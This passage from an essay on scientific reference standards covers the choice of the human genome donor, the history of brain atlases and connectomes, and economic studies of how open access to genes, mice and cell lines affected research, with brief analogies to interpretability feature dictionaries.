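The emails are good evidence of how RP11 was chosen because they are dated. Memories alone would be much weaker evidence, since Collins's and Waterston's have diverged so far in 25 years. The emails show the project's leaders settling on RP11 in the autumn of 1998, when it was the best library available and the deadline had just moved forward. The later history of the builds shows that nobody undid the choice because other people attached their data to the sequence, and each addition made starting again harder. This could happen without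 anyone believing that RP11 represented humanity well. The record is incomplete, because Roswell Park no longer has the consent forms and de Jong doesn't know where they are.

A single case cannot show how often early choices get locked in. People investigate the human reference genome because it became so important and so hard to replace. A reference that a field replaced with a better one in a year or two would leave few angry emails and attract few journalists. A historian would need a list of references that includes the forgettable ones to estimate how often lock-in happens. The archive also cannot show what would have happened if Collins had waited for more libraries. A true mosaic of ten people might have had more errors at the joins, and laboratories would still have attached their data to its coordinates.

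Interpretability researchers can look for this mechanism in their own field. A lab under pressure to publish may release whichever feature dictionary it has ready. That does little damage while the dictionary is easy to replace, but replacing it becomes harder as other people's labels, software and published findings come to refer to features by their numbers in that dictionary.

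## Case histories: how brain atlases set coordinates and names

Geneticists have mostly worked with one human reference sequence at a time, but neuroscientists have had dozens of brain atlases. *AtOM, an ontology model to standardize use of brain atlases* divides an atlas into four parts: reference data (usually images of one or more brains), a coordinate system, a set of borders and a list of names. A new edition can change one part without changing the others. Researchers who scan human brains have largely agreed on coordinates since the 1990s, but they have never agreed on borders.

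### Brodmann's numbered areas

Korbinian Brodmann joined Oskar Vogt's laboratory in Berlin in 1901, and Vogt suggested a systematic study of the cells in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Brodmann examined thin slices under a microscope, using a stain that shows cell bodies. Most of the cortex has six layers, but the layers' thickness and the size and density of their cells vary from place to place. Brodmann drew a border wherever the overall pattern changed and gave each area a number. Garey (2002), in *Korbinian Brodmann (1868-1918)*, counts 47 areas in the human brain.

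Brodmann's numbers let people in different specialities refer to the same place. Area 4 is the motor cortex and area 17 the main visual area, and neurosurgeons, physiologists and anatomists still use those numbers. Other anatomists published rival maps, but the numbers outlasted them all. Vogt and his wife Cécile, who studied nerve fibres instead of cells, found about four times as many areas. Percival Bailey and Gerhardt von Bonin accepted only about 19. Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas replaced the numbers with letters in 1925, but a later anatomist complained that they described almost exclusively Brodmann's areas.

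Brodmann was more cautious about his map than many of its users. He describes his 1909 book, available in English as *Brodmann's Localisation in the Cerebral Cortex* (2006), as a "first draft or outline". Some of the map's borders are sharp, but others are gradual, and area 31 has no clear border with two of its neighbours. Brodmann also drew one region wider than it really is on the surface maps so that its parts would be visible. He never states how many human brains the map is based on, though he thanks a colleague for "human brains", in the plural. A charitable trust of the city of Berlin paid for much of the research, after the university's medical faculty had blocked requests for its own funds.

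Brodmann kept changing the map, too. Judaš, Cepanec and Sedmak trace its versions from 1908 to 1914 in *Brodmann's map of the human cerebral cortex* and find some significant modifications. This may partly explain why sources disagree about the number of areas. *Pioneers of modern brain research*, for example, gives 43.

Brodmann used the same area numbers in his maps of monkeys, lemurs, rabbits and hedgehogs, but warned in a footnote that a shared number often indicated only a relative correspondence between species. In the guenon, an African monkey, area 12 is at the front tip of the brain, and Brodmann thought it matched human area 11 better than human area 12.

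### Talairach and Tournoux: coordinates from one brain

The French neurosurgeon Jean Talairach developed a coordinate system to help surgeons find structures deep in the brain that they could not see. He published its best-known version with Pierre Tournoux in 1988. The origin is the anterior commissure, a small bundle of fibres that links the two halves of the brain. A line from there to a second bundle, the posterior commissure, sets the front-to-back direction. Three distances in millimetres from the origin identify any point. Because heads differ in size and shape, the user first stretches or shrinks each part of a patient's brain image to match the atlas.

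The brain in the atlas came from the body of a 60-year-old woman, and Talairach and Tournoux labelled only one half of it. They wrote in their foreword that the method was "valid with precision only for the brain under consideration", as quoted in *Whole Brain Magnetic Resonance Image Atlases*, a review of existing atlases. According to the review, many users of the atlas, and of later ones derived from it, probably do not know about this limit.

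They also printed Brodmann's numbers on the sections. They placed the numbers by comparing the brain with Brodmann's illustrations by eye, without microscope work, and drew no exact borders, according to *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem* (Bohland, Bokil and colleagues, 2009). Programmers later traced the printed pages to make the Talairach Daemon, an online tool that returns a label for any coordinate. Researchers could then get a Brodmann number for any finding within seconds, although nobody had looked at the cells in that woman's cortex or in the people they had scanned.

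The coordinates were a much bigger success. Scanners in the 1980s and 1990s produced noisy images, so a faint response in one person's brain was hard to tell from chance. Evans, Janke and colleagues explain in *Brain templates and atlases* that a common coordinate frame lets researchers align and average many people's scans, which partly cancels the noise and preserves the shared response.

### The Montreal templates: from one brain to an average

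Alan Evans and colleagues at the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) wanted a template that did not depend on one unusual brain. They used magnetic resonance scans of 305 young, healthy people, whose average age was about 23 according to *Perspectives on Optimized Transcranial Electrical Stimulation*. Researchers marked landmarks by hand on 250 of the scans, scaled each scan to match the Talairach atlas and averaged the results. The McGill centre MCIN's own account, *MNI305 T1 atlas*, describes a second step in which software aligned scans to this first average to reduce manual errors and sharpen the image.

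The resulting template, MNI305, defines what researchers call MNI space. It has coordinates but no region borders of its own. Its coordinates differ slightly from Talairach's, by about 3.5 millimetres vertically. The template is also somewhat larger than most real brains, because averaging imperfectly aligned brains blurs their outer edges outwards.

A sharper successor, MNI152, came from the International Consortium for Brain Mapping, which four US health institutes funded (Mazziotta, 2001). *A probabilistic atlas and reference system for the human brain* describes the consortium's plans for a much larger dataset of 7,000 people aged 18 to 90. MNI152 used scans of 152 young adults, which its makers aligned to MNI305. The old coordinates therefore survived each improvement in the images, much as the human genome's curators kept old positions by issuing patches.

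The average did not fully replace single brains. In 1998 the Montreal group scanned one man 27 times and combined the scans into a very clear image called Colin27. MNI's *Colin 27 Average Brain, Stereotaxic Registration Model* explains that the group intended it for drawing regions, not as a coordinate standard, but that its high definition "proved too attractive to the community". The 1996 version of SPM, a widely used program for analysing brain scans, had already used a single person's brain as its template, according to a help file reproduced on the MRC CBU Imaging Wiki's *Templates* page. The Montreal group had supplied the data but never recommended it as a standard, and SPM's developers in London chose it themselves.

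The Montreal researchers arrived at a type specimen differently from the genome project. They were not competing with a company, and a better-founded average already existed. Researchers chose the individual brain because its sharp image was easier to work with than the blurred average.

### Pooling thousands of experiments

The largest benefit of shared coordinates is that researchers can combine studies that weren't designed to be combined. Suppose one laboratory scans people reading and reports a peak of activity at (−42, 22, 4), meaning 42 millimetres left of the origin, 22 in front of it and 4 above it. If another laboratory studying memory reports a peak 3 millimetres away, a reader can see that the two results nearly coincide, even if the laboratories named the place differently.

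The BrainMap database collects such coordinates from published papers. In *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest* (2009), Stephen Smith and colleagues used it to combine experiments on nearly 30,000 people. They put the coordinates into one space, then turned each experiment's list of peaks into an image by replacing every point with a small blurred ball. They then used a statistical method to find networks, which are sets of places that tend to appear together across experiments.

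*ICN_Atlas*, a tool for describing brain scans, includes one such analysis, which split the BrainMap data into 20 components, of which 18 were networks and two were noise. Smith and colleagues applied the same method to scans of 36 people at rest and found many of the same networks. No single laboratory could have run all the experiments behind this result, and researchers could pool the coordinates without agreeing on where any brain region begins or ends.

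A list of peaks leaves out most of each original image, and stretching different brains to fit one template introduces errors. But the networks from the pooled data matched those from a separate set of complete scans, which is good evidence that the coordinates were accurate enough for this purpose.

### The Allen mouse framework

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded the Allen Institute and paid for its first atlas, which maps where thousands of genes are active in the mouse brain. To display that data, the institute made a reference atlas from the stained brain of a single mouse. In 2015 it released a three-dimensional replacement, the Common Coordinate Framework. *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem* describes the framework's third version as an average of 1,675 mouse brains, with detail down to a hundredth of a millimetre. Anatomists drew 207 structures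 directly in three dimensions, including 43 regions of cortex. They looked for borders in the average image and checked them against other data, such as gene activity and nerve connections.

Averaging works better for laboratory mice than for people, because the mice are genetically similar and their cortex is smooth. Neuroscientists now use the framework to record where individual cell types are found, and the European platform EBRAINS uses it as its mouse reference. The BRAIN Initiative, a US government programme, is helping to refine it. Free access probably encouraged its adoption. *A neuroscientist's guide to using murine brain atlases* points out that reusing an image from a printed atlas may require the publisher's permission, whereas digital atlases are usually open.

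Neuroscientists haven't settled on one set of mouse borders, though. The older Franklin-Paxinos atlas, which experts also drew by hand from stained sections, remains in common use. *Enhanced and unified anatomical labeling for a common mouse brain atlas* describes a 2019 attempt to combine its labels with the Allen atlas's. The Allen borders also change between editions. *DeMBA*, an atlas of the developing mouse brain, notes that the 2022 edition divides the hippocampus and olfactory bulb more finely than the 2017 edition, so a laboratory needs to state which one it used.

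Outsiders have also repaired the framework. Piluso, Verasztó and colleagues (2025), in *An extended and improved CCFv3 annotation and Nissl atlas*, found that it did not fully cover the front and back ends of the brain, and that the accompanying volume of stained sections did not line up with it. They filled in the missing parts and then aligned 734 stained brains to the result. Anyone with the files and the expertise could have done the same, which is an advantage over a printed atlas, though users now have another version to choose from.

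### The Human Connectome Project's borders

The US National Institutes of Health funded the Human Connectome Project to scan about 1,200 young adults at high quality. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues used scans of 210 of them to map the human cortex in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*. The map has 180 areas on each side of the brain, 97 of them new.

*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* explains the method. The team averaged several measurements across people: the thickness of the cortex, its myelin (the fatty coating of nerve fibres), its activity during tasks, and which parts rise and fall in activity together at rest. Software then calculated how quickly each measurement changed from one point to the next. If the myelin readings along a line were 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.6, the steps between them would be 0,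 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the step of 0.4 would suggest a border. Where several measurements had steep steps in the same place, a person sketched a border and an algorithm refined it. Neuroanatomists then reviewed each area and compared it with earlier maps.

Glasser and colleagues also trained a program to recognise each area by its combination of measurements, and it detected 96.6 percent of the areas in people who were not in its training data. The program can find an area even when it is in an unusual place in someone's brain, which an atlas that assigns labels only by coordinates can't do. But the result mainly shows that the areas are repeatable, and a repeatable border could still divide a region that works as one unit.

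### Why the regions do not match

Atlas makers use different evidence. Brodmann used cells, the Vogts used fibres, and many scanner-based atlases use the folds of the cortex because ordinary scans do not show cells. These features need not change at the same places. For example, Brodmann found that the border between areas 41 and 42, which are involved in hearing, does not follow the nearest groove. Makers also choose different levels of detail, and *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Parcellation of the Cortical Surface* compares atlases that range from seven networks to 1,000 parcels. Any sharp line is partly arbitrary where one area changes gradually into the next.

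For a long time, neuroscientists treated the mismatch between atlases as a problem of vocabulary and compiled lists of synonyms. Bohland and colleagues compared the regions themselves, regardless of name. They applied eight labelling methods to the left-hemisphere grey matter of the Colin27 brain template and measured how much each region overlapped with every region in the other atlases.

| Atlas | Regions | Grey matter labelled | Basis |
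|---|---|---|---|
| AAL | 62 | 93.2% | Hand-drawn on Colin27 |
| ICBM | 49 | 92.5% | Drawn on Colin27 |
| Harvard-Oxford | 56 | 86.7% | Most likely label from many hand-labelled scans |
| LPBA40 | 29 | 97.0% | Most likely label from many hand-labelled scans |
| Tourville and Guenther | 65 | 81.1% | Software labels that an expert adjusted |
| Talairach, large regions | 49 | 76.7% | One brain, converted to MNI space |
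| Talairach, Brodmann areas | 68 | 26.5% | One brain, converted to MNI space |
| Cell-based areas | 29 | 21.6% | Most likely area from microscope studies |

Their basic measure is a conditional probability. If region i comes from one atlas and region j from another, P(i|j) = (volume that i and j share) / (volume of j). This is the chance that a point in j is also in i. P(i|j) usually differs from P(j|i) because the regions have different sizes.

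The ICBM atlas's Superior Temporal region and AAL's Superior Temporal Gyrus have similar names but only partly overlap, a relationship that no list of synonyms could express. Only 33 percent of the ICBM region lies inside AAL's Superior Temporal Gyrus, while 36 percent lies inside AAL's Middle Temporal Gyrus. In the other direction, 71 percent of AAL's Superior Temporal Gyrus lies inside the ICBM region, so the AAL region must be less than half the size of the ICBM one (0.33 / 0.71 = 0.46).

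On average, a region in one atlas overlapped with about five regions in each of the other atlases. The best matches were mostly deep brain structures with clear edges, such as the putamen. Matches in the cortex were usually worse.

Bohland and colleagues then tested whether whole atlases agreed more than they would by chance. They generated random maps, each with the same number of connected regions as a real atlas, and compared 1,000 random pairs for each real pair. They excluded the cell-based atlas because it covers so little of the brain, which left 21 pairs. On a standard index of agreement, only three of those pairs agreed more than chance would predict.

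That result overstates the disagreement, because the index lowers a pair's score when one atlas divides the other's region into smaller parts, even if the outer border is identical. AAL and ICBM, for instance, failed this test, although both describe the brain that the study used. AAL divides the cerebellum in detail, while ICBM treats it as one piece. Bohland and colleagues designed a second index that does not penalise subdivision. On that index, most pairs agreed more than expected by chance, and AAL and ICBM agreed most, but no pair came close to perfect agreement.

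Nearly all the remaining failures involved the Talairach labels, and poor alignment caused much of the problem. The atlas marks Brodmann's areas on a thin strip of cortex. Even after conversion to MNI space, the strip lined up poorly with the test brain's cortex, so most of the grey matter got no label. When the researchers gave unlabelled points the nearest label, coverage rose from about 26 to 79 percent and agreement improved considerably. The study used only one half of one brain, and it measured the combined effect of border differences and alignment errors because readers of published papers have to deal with both. It therefore doesn't show how much anatomists themselves disagree.

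Newer maps still disagree. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* (2024) compared the Human Connectome Project's 180 areas with a map based on myelin and found that 61 corresponded. It concludes that there is still no universal map of the human cortex. Researchers at Jülich in Germany, who use statistical tests to locate cell borders, have split some of Brodmann's areas. *Revised cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human premotor cortex identifies seven areas* (2025) examined ten brains and found seven areas in a part of the cortex that Brodmann mostly labelled 6. Two of them, 6v1 and 6v2, keep Brodmann's number in their names.

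Bohland and colleagues doubt that neuroscientists should adopt a single set of borders, because different purposes call for different maps. That seems right, but using several maps works only because the field has shared coordinates for translating between them. Researchers can similarly compare two dictionaries trained on the same layer of one AI model by running both on the same activations and measuring the overlap, but dictionaries for different models have no such shared reference.

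### Atlases and objectivity

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, in *Objectivity* (2007), argue that atlases teach a field what its objects look like, and that ideas about what makes an atlas trustworthy have changed. In the eighteenth century, atlas makers drew an ideal type and left out the quirks of individual specimens. In the nineteenth, many distrusted their own selections and tried to let instruments such as cameras record individual specimens, quirks included, an approach Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity. In the twentieth century, experts more openly used trained judgement to interpret what the instruments recorded. Older ideals survived alongside newer ones.

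Their ideals are easy to recognise in brain atlases, though often in atlases made long after those ideals first became common. Brodmann's schematic map of 1909 resembles the ideal type. Talairach and Tournoux presented an individual brain eight decades later. MNI305 is harder to place, because software averaged the scans mechanically but the result is a smooth, typical brain that matches no individual. The Connectome Project combined algorithms with expert review. The account also doesn't explain which atlas people will use. Colin27 became popular because it was sharp and easy to get, although its makers thought an average was the better standard.

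In *Voxels in the Brain* (2001), a study of the shift to digital atlases, Anne Beaulieu argues that brain mappers came to base objectivity on automated measurement and statistics from many people, and that they began to measure differences between brains, which atlas makers had once treated as a nuisance. The atlas also became a tool for processing new scans. The Connectome Project's program for finding areas in individuals, which came 15 years later, fits this description well.

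These atlases still depended on human judgement after automation, but people exercised it earlier in the process, where users were less likely to see it. People placed the landmarks for the first Montreal average. They also divided one man's scan into 142 regions by hand, and software then copied those labels to everyone else's scans. The choice of whom to scan mattered too, since an average of healthy adults in their twenties measures variation only within that group.

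In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which examines the classification of diseases, nursing work and race, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue more broadly that people stop noticing a classification once it is part of forms, databases and daily routines. They argue that it still favours some points of view over others and becomes hard to change.

Brodmann's areas illustrate the first point. *Evolution of Human Brain Atlases* reports that BrainMap uses digital Brodmann areas from the Talairach atlas but hides them from the user. Someone who reads "Brodmann area 40" in a results table sees a precise label, but not Brodmann's drawing, the comparison by eye or the conversion between coordinate systems that produced it. Bowker and Star's point about cost is less convincing here. Researchers criticised the Talairach brain from the start, built MNI space to replace it, and largely succeeded within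 about a decade. This worked because the new coordinates were close to the old ones and a formula could convert between the two. The Brodmann labels were harder to replace because better ones required years of microscope work.

### Connectomes of the worm, the fly and the mouse

A connectome maps individual neurons and the synapses through which they signal to one another. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice.

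John White and colleagues published the first nearly complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system in 1986, in *The structure of the nervous system of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. Working at a laboratory of Britain's Medical Research Council, they combined images from several worms. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and almost every worm has the same ones, so each neuron has a name that any laboratory can use. This makes them more like genes, which have fixed addresses in the genome, than anything in the human cortex is.

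In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses in the brain of one adult female fruit fly, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Software did most of the tracing, and scientists and volunteers around the world corrected it. In 2025 Stuart Berg and colleagues released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, which let researchers compare the sexes.

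The mouse map covers only about a cubic millimetre of one brain, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. The MICrONS project, which received US intelligence research funding, described it in the 2025 paper *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a neuron responded to with what it was connected to.

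The fly also provided a rare test of cell-type names based on one animal. An earlier project had mapped about half of another female's brain and sorted its neurons into types. Philipp Schlegel and colleagues, in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024), looked for those types in the new brain. They could match nearly all individual neurons by shape, but could not reliably find about one-third of the proposed types. Many of the types had been divided too finely, based on differences that didn't recur. Schlegel and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which cells belong to one type if each is more similar to cells in another brain than to any other cell in its own. Applying this rule requires at least two brains. Strong connections were much more consistent between the animals than weak ones.

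Neuroscientists disagree about how much such a map explains. Two impressive studies of the fly support the optimists. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple simulation of the whole brain from its wiring, used it to predict which neurons would trigger feeding movements, and confirmed predictions by activating neurons in real flies. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a similar model of the fly's visual system. It agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, but they first had to train it to detect motion because the wiring did not supply every property of the neurons.

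Sceptics reply that wiring leaves out too much. Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) that chemicals released in the brain can change what a fixed circuit does, so one diagram may contain many working circuits. Experiments on the worm support this view. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated its neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, across more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also signal without synapses. Another complication is that even genetically identical worms have partly different wiring, as Daniel Witvliet and colleagues (2021) found.

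Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) offer a way to reconcile the two sides. In simulations, they gave two networks the same wiring but different neuron properties, and trained one to imitate the other. Wiring alone often left much of the network's activity undetermined, but adding recordings from a small subset of neurons could determine most of the rest. This suggests that the mouse project was right to record activity first, and that the fly models succeeded partly because their builders knew what the circuits were for.

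Most of the sceptics' objections do not apply to an artificial neural network, since its file is a complete record of it and copies do not vary. Another objection does apply, which is that researchers can have a complete and correct map and still give its parts misleading names. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), where they used standard methods from neuroscience to analyse an old computer chip whose wiring and activity they knew completely. When they disabled transistors one by one, they found some that only one video game needed. A neuroscientist might have called these the "Donkey Kong" transistors, but they carried out basic operations that were not specific to the game. A chip is not a brain, and better methods might do better.

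## Natural experiments: what open access to research materials did

The genome project's archive shows why its leaders settled on one donor, but not how much research would have followed a different decision. Economists have come closer to answering that kind of question about access by finding occasions when some research materials became easier to obtain and similar ones did not, then comparing what scientists did with each. Four of these studies, none of them about AI, cover human genes, engineered mice, cell cultures and maps of cancer mutations. Mice and cell cultures aren't references in the way a genome is, but as with a genome, a single laboratory makes them and many others can build on them.

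### How the comparison works

Suppose scientists publish 10 papers a year on mouse strain A and 10 on strain B. The owner of strain A then drops its licence fee, and in the following year scientists publish 15 papers on A and 12 on B. Papers on A rose by 5, but papers on B rose by 2 without any change in its terms, so the field was probably growing anyway. The estimated effect of dropping the fee is therefore 5 − 2 = 3 papers a year. Economists call this method difference in differences:

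effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Citation studies usually compare ratios instead, because a popular strain gains more papers than an obscure one from the same percentage growth. Here A grew by a factor of 1.5 and B by a factor of 1.2. Since 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, the estimated effect is 25 percent.

The two strains don't need to be equally popular at the start, because the method compares changes in popularity. But it assumes that A's popularity would have grown like B's if the fee had stayed. That would be false if the owner dropped the fee because interest in A was about to rise sharply, or if scientists delayed their experiments because they knew the fee would end. Researchers can check whether A was already growing faster than B, and whether there was a burst of papers just after the change. They can't observe what would have happened to A with the fee in place, so some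 doubt always remains.

### What Celera gave away and what it charged for

Celera, the company that raced the public project to sequence the human genome, published an incomplete draft in 2001 and stopped sequencing that year. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001, about 6 percent of the known total, and followed them until 2009.

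Anyone could view these genes on Celera's website or order them on a free DVD, after agreeing not to commercialise the data or pass it on. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research and publish their results. Celera also sold access to larger institutions, reportedly charging universities and nonprofits $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, and drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. The public project, by contrast, posted its sequence online within 24 hours for anyone to use.

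It was public knowledge that the Human Genome Project would release the same genes by 2003, so Celera's customers were paying for a head start of about two years. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said of three drug companies that had signed up, "They didn't want to wait for it."

Williams compared Celera's genes with the 2,851 other genes that became available in 2001.

| Outcome | Celera's genes | Other genes |
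|---|---|---|
| Average publications per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least tentative evidence of a link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with strong evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes that laboratories used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had led to papers and diagnostic tests at the same rate as the others, scientists would have published about 1,400 more papers on them, and about 40 more of the genes would have had a test. Counting tests is useful because companies publish less of their research than universities do. If the restrictions shifted research towards companies, that shift could reduce the number of papers without reducing the amount of research, but it should not reduce the number of tests.

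### Whether Celera's genes were less promising

These raw differences probably exaggerate the harm. Part of the public project targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera was more likely to be first with genes that interested fewer people. Williams measured each gene's promise by the number of papers on it from 1970 to 2000, and Celera's genes had fewer. Adjusting for those earlier papers reduces the publication gap from 0.88 to 0.33 papers per gene, so more than half of the raw gap may reflect which genes Celera held rather than the terms it set. But the gap in tentative links to traits barely changes with the same adjustment, from 16.2 to 15.8 percentage points.

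Because earlier papers are an imperfect measure of promise, Williams ran two more checks. One compared research on each gene before and after Celera's restrictions ended, so a gene's lasting qualities can't explain the change. Publications rose in the first year after a gene became public and stayed higher through 2009. If researchers had merely held back finished papers until the restrictions ended, publications would have spiked and then fallen, but Williams found no clear sign of this.

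The other check compares only Celera's genes with one another. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene does not reliably predict the year it was resequenced. Whether Celera held a gene for one year or two was therefore probably close to random. Publications rose in 2002 for the genes that became public that year, and in 2003 for the rest. After that, scientists published at similar rates on both groups, but the genes that Celera held longer did not catch up in the number of known links to traits. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research, though the difference between the groups is statistically weak in several years.

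In the 2013 revision of the paper, Williams puts the overall loss at 20 to 30 percent, but the individual estimates vary more widely. With the fullest set of controls, Celera's terms reduced publications by about 12 percent and tentative links by 28 percent, relative to the average gene. The check that follows genes over time gives reductions of 45 and 22 percent. So the study is much stronger evidence that the terms reduced research than of the size of the reduction. When a gene left Celera's control, it also entered the public databases that geneticists already searched, so greater convenience may explain some of the increase in research that followed.

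Williams takes Celera's entry as given and studies only the effects of its terms, so the results don't show whether that entry was good or bad overall. Many observers thought competition from Celera sped up the public project. If so, research on the whole genome could start earlier, which may have been worth more than the research lost on 6 percent of genes. The results do suggest that a government could have done better by paying Celera a lump sum to make its genes public, which would have rewarded the company without restricting anyone.

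Total research may also have fallen by less than the estimate suggests, because some scientists who avoided Celera's genes presumably worked on other genes instead. The harm in those cases is that they chose projects they would otherwise have ranked lower, and that harm could be small or large.

### New researchers and new topics

DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice. The Onco method inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or other diseases, and the Cre-lox method can switch a gene off in chosen tissues. To use either kind of mouse legally, a university had to sign a licence that required it to report to DuPont every year on the progress of its experiments, limit its sharing of mice with other laboratories, and give DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product. Few universities signed. A laboratory could try to engineer its own mouse, but this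 took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

In July 1998, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated easier terms for academics using Cre-lox mice, and a year later it did the same for Onco mice. Researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

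In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues used this change to study which topics scientists pursue and how much research they do. A 2009 draft under the same title describes the comparison in detail. The agreements affected 130 of the 2,171 mouse strains in the study. Scientists could obtain nearly all the others freely throughout the period, because the University of Utah never enforced its patent on the most common engineering method. Scientists who use a strain normally cite the article that first described it, so citations are a reasonable record of who used which mouse.

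The researchers allowed up to two years for new experiments to reach print. After that, citations to the affected mice were 30 percent higher than the comparison with other mice would predict. The effect grew from 22 percent in the first three years to 43 percent later. Delayed projects alone could not easily explain this growth, since they would have caused only a temporary surge.

Most of the additional citations came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38 percent. Among those who had cited it, the increase was 13 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Murray and colleagues measured the range of topics using the keywords that a citation database assigns to each paper. Keywords that were new for a given mouse became 26 percent more common, while those already associated with it declined slightly, if at all. If the additional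 papers had mostly repeated earlier research, the established keywords should have increased too.

High access costs most discourage experiments by laboratories that have an untested idea but no access yet, because they have to pay the full cost before they know whether the idea is any good. A laboratory that already has a licence and a colony of mice can carry on in its own speciality.

The finding on diversity is less secure than the finding on total research. In a later lecture, *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) showed a stricter test that allows the affected mice their own long-term trend. Total citations still rise, by about 15 percent at first and then by an additional 5 percent a year. The estimates for new keywords remain higher than those for familiar ones, but the initial rise in new keywords is no longer statistically significant.

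Murray and colleagues found no decline in the invention of new mice after access became easier, contrary to what supporters of strong patents might expect. But the agreements covered only nonprofit research, so DuPont could presumably still charge companies, and academics often create mice for reasons other than licence income. The result is weak evidence about what a company would do if it had to give its material to everyone, including competitors.

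### Disclosure and usable access

When a laboratory discloses a result, other people can read about it, but they have usable access only if they can also get the material, trust that it is correctly labeled, and know what they may do with it. The gap between disclosure and usable access can be large. Academics could read, use and publish on Celera's gene sequences for free, yet there was less research on these genes.

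Williams suggests several reasons. One scientist was unsure whether the ban on redistribution meant she couldn't share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to commercialise their discoveries, since this was during the biotechnology boom and the line between academic and commercial research was vague. Celera was also applying for patents on many genes, and nobody knew at the time that most of the applications would fail.

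Companies had different problems. They usually negotiated a licence only after making a discovery, when they had already spent money on the research and had little bargaining power. They also had to describe the discovery to Celera, which developed its own products and could have copied it. Williams's explanations fit the results, but the study doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

Comparing the two kinds of DuPont mice helps separate the effect of physical access from that of legal permission. Cre-lox mice were hard to get before 1998. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds research mice, had been supplying Onco mice since the early 1990s in defiance of DuPont, so scientists could get them but risked a lawsuit, especially if their research had commercial uses. According to Murray and colleagues, the Cre-lox agreement increased citations in basic-research journals by 120 percent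 and had no effect in applied journals, while the Onco agreement increased citations in applied journals by 57 percent and had no significant effect in basic ones. This suggests that basic research mostly needed the mice themselves, while applied research needed protection from lawsuits. But only 28 of the strains were Cre-lox mice, so the 120 percent figure in particular could be quite inaccurate.

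Cell cultures provide a third case, in which scientists already had permission and some physical access. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which collect, check, store and distribute living materials such as cells and microorganisms. The largest, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, took over three collections of cells, two in the early 1980s and the third from 1994. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering gave up theirs because of funding pressures, and the third moved when the scientist who ran it changed jobs. Since these reasons had little to do with demand for the cells, the transfers make a good natural experiment.

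In their 2010 manuscript, Furman and Stern matched 108 articles that described the transferred cells with 108 similar articles from the same journals. The articles on the transferred cells were already receiving about twice as many citations before the transfer, so a simple comparison would have wrongly attributed that advantage to ATCC as well. After the transfer, their citations rose by a further 57 to 135 percent, depending on the method, after showing no clear upward trend in the previous nine years. The increase was about 40 percent soon after the transfer and more than 125 percent ten years later.

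These cells were publicly available before the move, without patents or formal transfer agreements, but scientists had to ask the laboratory that held them, which might be slow to reply or send the wrong cells. Getting the wrong cells was a serious risk because a fast-growing line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of supposedly different cell lines, and scientists had published years of cancer research on cells they had misidentified. ATCC tested the cells it received, stored them long term, and supplied outsiders on the same terms as the original researchers' friends.

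Some detailed results suggest the checking mattered. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations rose by 116 percent for articles in lesser-known journals and by 70 percent for those in leading ones. Readers may have had more doubts about findings in lesser-known journals, so an independent check of the cells would have reassured them more. Furman and Stern also found that the increase came from papers that spanned several subjects, while citations from single-subject papers fell modestly. Like the mouse results, this suggests that better access broadens the use of a material.

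The study can't fully separate the effect of checking from the effects of storage, easier ordering or publicity. ATCC's catalogue lists the article that goes with each culture, so people might cite that article instead of another one on the same cells. Furman and Stern tested this by looking at related articles by the same authors, and found that citations to those also rose. Still, some scientists may have used the cells before ATCC held them without citing anything.

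Usable access can also be cheap. *A Penny for your Quotes?*, an earlier presentation by Furman and Stern (2007), put the cost of a deposit at about $10,000 and the gain at 8 to 37 additional citations over five years. That is roughly $270 to $1,240 per citation, against $2,400 to $4,200 for ordinary university research. Furman and Stern concluded that spending on access produces 3 to 10 times as much as spending on another experiment. Citations are a crude measure of value, and the figure could not hold for every material, since a deposit that nobody wants gains no citations.

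### Cancer maps and the firms that used them

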